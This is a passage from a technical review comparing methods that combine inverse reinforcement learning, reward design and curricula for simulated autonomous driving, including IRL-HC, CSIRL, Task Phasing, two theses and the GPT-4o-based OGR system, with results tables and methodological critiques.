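Each weight is roughly a thousandth of the difference between the two totals. Distances add up at every step, so their differences are above 90. A collision ends the drive, so it happens at most once, and its difference is 0.005. The method therefore gives collisions very little weight, even though the expert never crashes and the random policy does.

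IRL-HC protects some weights from this. The designer chooses starting values by hand for four of the 46 weights (0.4, 0.01, −0.1 and −0.8), and the others start at zero. In each round, the four can move by a combined distance of at most 0.05, so the weight that starts at −0.8 would need at least 16 rounds to reach zero. If the new weights fail a test of progress, only the other weights change in that round.

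The same test controls the curriculum, which limits the number of steps in a drive. The limit rises when the weights pass the test and the car also survives long enough. When the car crashes, the simulator goes back several frames and lets the expert drive through the dangerous moment. The learner trains on both the crash and the expert's recovery.

The table gives the average distance driven without a collision, in metres. Shen and colleagues trained each method three times and tested it 100 times.

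| Method | Open space, moving cars | Street, fixed obstacles | Street, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward only | 72.9 | 59.7 | 39.7 |
| IRL only | 228.8 | 69.4 | 33.2 |
| IRL and rescues | 241.4 | 103.6 | 61.5 |
| IRL and hand-set weights | 235.6 | 140.4 | 133.9 |
| IRL, hand-set weights and curriculum | 253.8 | 305.6 | 202.8 |
| All parts | 279.1 | 733.5 | 335.9 |

Shen and colleagues note that under a simple reward for arriving without a collision, cars sometimes stopped forever or drove in small circles. In the hardest scene, the hand-written reward and IRL do about equally badly alone, but adding the hand-set weights to IRL quadruples the distance. Removing the rescues from the full method reduces the distance by 40 percent in that scene and by 58 percent among fixed obstacles. Removing the curriculum as well reduces the remaining distance by a further 34 and 54 percent, respectively.

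These are large effects, but the experiment didn't test a hand-written reward with a curriculum and no demonstrations, which might have done nearly as well. The rescues also give the full method new help from the expert during training. Plain IRL, GAIL and AIRL don't get this help, so the claim that the full method drives up to ten times as far doesn't compare them on equal data. Shen and colleagues add that their results are fairly sensitive to the initial conditions. In a separate count without the rescues, the car still collided 78 times in 10,000 steps in the hardest scene, down from 111 with plain IRL.

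### CSIRL: subgoals along an expert's drive

IRL-HC lengthens the drive by a fixed proportion each time. *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2023) instead bases the next stage on where in the expert's drive the learner's predictions become uncertain. Its method, CSIRL, trains five networks to predict returns and measures how much their predictions disagree in each state of the expert's drive. The next subgoal is the first state where the disagreement is more than five times its running average.

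For example, if the disagreement in successive states is 1, 1.2, 1.1 and 6, the running average before the last state is about 1.1. Since 6 is more than five times that, the fourth state becomes the subgoal. In a roundabout, CSIRL's subgoals were first the entrance, then the first exit, which the car had to pass, and then the second exit, where it had to leave.

The learner gets a reward for approaching the subgoal. Liu and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping, but the policy-invariance theorem is of little use here because there is no true reward underneath. If the potential were zero at the end of every drive, the shaping rewards would cancel out and all policies would score the same. The printed formula also puts the discount factor on the wrong term and, taken literally, rewards moving away from the subgoal, presumably because of a sign error. A second reward comes from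 a network that is adjusted during training to make the policy act more like the expert.

Liu and colleagues gave each method 25 demonstrations from a planner and trained it five times. The table shows the average share of the route completed.

| Method | Motorway | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRL | 85% | 92% | 86% | 74% |
| IQ-Learn, the strongest other IRL method overall | 52% | 49% | 36% | 10% |
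| Copying the expert's actions | 10% | 13% | 14% | 4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a distance reward | 10% | 6% | 11% | 9% |
| Random actions | 2% | 1% | 16% | 4% |

CSIRL's lead over the other IRL methods is too large to be chance. Its lead over the designed distance reward means less, because that reward was plainly a poor choice for avoiding traffic and did worse than random actions at the intersection.

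When Liu and colleagues removed the second reward, CSIRL performed much worse on the motorway, about as well when merging, and less consistently in the other two tasks. They did not test removing the curriculum. Comparing CSIRL with a version that uses fixed, evenly spaced subgoals would show whether choosing subgoals by disagreement matters. CSIRL also assumes that the expert is optimal, and Liu and colleagues warn that poor demonstrations could produce conflicting subgoals.

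### Task phasing: replacing a learned reward with the true one

A demonstrator's mistakes matter less if the learned reward is only temporary. Bajaj, Sharon and Stone (2023), in *Task Phasing*, use AIRL to infer a dense reward from imperfect demonstrations and then remove it gradually. At stage β, the reward is

$$R_\beta = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{learned}} + R_{\text{true}}$$

and β rises from 0 to 1. The learned reward shows the policy roughly what to do, and the sparse true reward decides in the end.

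They prove that this never lowers the true return, provided that training finds the best policy at each stage. Let D and F be the learned and true returns of the best policy at β, and D′ and F′ those of the best policy at a later stage β′. Each policy is best at its own stage, so

$$(1-\beta)D + F \ge (1-\beta)D' + F'$$

$$(1-\beta')D' + F' \ge (1-\beta')D + F$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives (β′ − β)(D − D′) ≥ 0, so D ≥ D′. The second inequality then gives F′ − F ≥ (1 − β′)(D − D′) ≥ 0, so the true return cannot fall.

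The condition is hard to meet. For example, a demonstrator might always avoid a left turn by taking a detour. Suppose the learned reward gives 2 for the detour, while the true reward gives 1 more for the left turn than for the detour. The detour stays best until β reaches 0.5, when the best choice suddenly switches to the left turn, which the policy has never been trained to make. Bajaj and colleagues show that such jumps can make one small step as hard as training from scratch. Rewarding some randomness in the policy's actions smooths the change.

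They also tested a version that gradually gives the learner control instead of changing the reward. At each step, the learner drives with probability β and the demonstrator drives otherwise. This works badly when a single mistake can't be undone. If each of the learner's actions has a 1 percent chance of ruining the drive, the chance of completing a 200-step drive is 82 percent when the learner controls a tenth of the steps, 37 percent when it controls half and 13 percent when it controls all of them.

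The experiments covered a tank game and two robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. Phasing out the reward beat the demonstrator in both robot-arm tasks but got stuck in the game. Phasing in control beat the demonstrator in the game, but in the robot-arm tasks the learner controlled at most about half of the steps on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or phasing, failed. Phasing out the reward looks like the safer choice for driving because a car can recover from a slight drift but not from a crash, though results from a tank game and robot arms are weak evidence about traffic.

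### Small tests that remove one part

Two student theses isolate the effect of a curriculum better than the driving studies do, but they are weaker evidence because they used very simple environments and were not peer-reviewed.

In a bachelor's thesis, *What are the implications of Curriculum Learning strategy on IRL methods?*, Vlasenko (2023) trained AIRL on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent collects rewards on its way to a target. Training converged about twice as fast when the first 200,000 of the million steps used a 5-by-5 grid. When demonstrations were scarce, 50 steps of demonstration from the small grid plus 50 from the large one worked about as well as 100 from the large one.

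Vlasenko also tried a curriculum like the one in IRL-HC, which begins with very short episodes and lengthens them. It did worse than no curriculum, perhaps because a two-step episode rarely reaches the target. The original program had paired the last action of each episode with the first observation of the next. Fixing this error raised the average return from −1.5 to 3, compared with 3.9 for the expert.

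*Navigating in a Simulated Environment with Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning* (Martinkevič, 2018), the master's thesis mentioned earlier for its success with a sparse reward, also tested a shaped reward with and without the curriculum. A toy car had to get past obstacles to a finish line. The sparse reward was 1 for arriving, and the shaped reward was 0.1 for each tenth of the distance. The table shows how many steps each version needed to reach an average reward of 0.75 on the full task, averaged over five runs.

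| Reward | No curriculum | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Never | 120,000 |
| Shaped | 60,000 | 90,000 |

The curriculum made it possible to learn from the sparse reward but slowed learning from the shaped one, which reached the same final level with or without a curriculum. Martinkevič concludes that a curriculum and a shaped reward can interfere with each other when they encourage the same behaviour. Part of the delay came from the training setup, because the program could change lessons only every 10,000 steps and the car had to pass four lessons before the full task. The rows for the two rewards are also not quite comparable, because a car that always stops four-fifths of the way along earns 0.8 from the shaped reward and nothing from the sparse one.

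### Language models that write the reward and the curriculum

A reward and a curriculum can also work against each other if they change at different times. CuRLA's comparison agent, for instance, spent its first 1,500 episodes in traffic with no penalty for collisions. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, tried to avoid such mismatches by having GPT-4o plan both together. Their system, OGR, gives the model several roles:

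1. A coordinator sets the aim of the current training stage.
2. Other copies of the model write the reward as code and choose the traffic density and speeds.
3. PPO trains policies in five parallel branches with different proposals.
4. A reviewer looks at the test results, including images, and picks the policy that starts the next stage.

In one early stage, the model recommended a simple reward for lane keeping, smooth control and arrival because there was little traffic. That reward is sensible only while the road stays nearly empty. OGR revises the reward every 1,000 episodes but the curriculum every 100, so if it added traffic early in that 1,000-episode interval, the car could drive for up to 900 episodes under a reward meant for a nearly empty road.

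The table shows success rates for overtaking in dense CARLA traffic, over 100 test drives per method.

| Reward | Curriculum | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | None | 62% |
| Written by an expert | Designed by an expert | 77% |
| Written by a model, first attempt | None | 48% |
| Written by a model, after five revisions | None | 70% |
| OGR without the coordinator | OGR without the coordinator | 89% |
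| OGR | OGR | 93% |

Adding the expert's curriculum to an expert-written reward raised success by 15 points, more than replacing that reward with the model's revised one did. Removing the coordinator from OGR lowered success by 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 drives. Peng and colleagues did not remove OGR's reward or its curriculum separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 93 percent success rate.

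The comparison used the same learning algorithm settings for every method, but perhaps not the same amount of simulation. If each of the five branches runs for the full number of drives, OGR used about five times as much simulation as the expert's versions. OGR also had the advantage of picking the best branch at every stage. On the left turn at a junction without traffic lights, it succeeded in 97 percent of drives in light traffic and 90 percent in dense traffic. All the failures were collisions. OGR uses no demonstrations, so these results provide no evidence about IRL.

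### When the reward's errors reach the curriculum

Combining methods creates a further risk if a learned reward is also used to choose which scenes the car practises. An example is a reward that gives collisions almost no weight, like the one in IRL-HC's first test, combined with a curriculum that uses MaxMC, the difference between the best return so far and the predicted return.

In one junction, the car turns at once. Half of its drives arrive and earn 1, and the other half end in a crash near the exit and earn 0.9 for progress. In a second junction, the car nearly always waits for a safe gap and earns 0.5 because of the lost time, but it once squeezed through and earned 1. Under a true reward of 1 for arrival and −1 for a collision, the priorities are the other way round:

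| Junction | Priority with the learned reward | Priority with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at once, crashes half the time | 0.05 | 1 |
| Waits and arrives safely | 0.5 | 0 |

The curriculum drops the junction where the car crashes and keeps replaying the one where it drives well, until the car stops waiting there too. The car would also learn some of this from a flawed reward under random sampling, but the curriculum concentrates practice on the scenes where the reward is most misleading.

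Choosing scenes by collisions and arrivals, which the simulator records directly, avoids the second error. IRL-HC does this in part, since it lengthens the drives only if the car has survived long enough. CSIRL doesn't, because it selects subgoals by the disagreement between networks, and those networks learn from the reward that the subgoals define.

Selecting better training scenes can't fix a faulty reward, as the results with CL4AD's realism scores showed. But the simulator's record helps the designer find the fault. If a scene has a high learned return and frequent collisions, the reward is wrong, and more training with that reward will not help.
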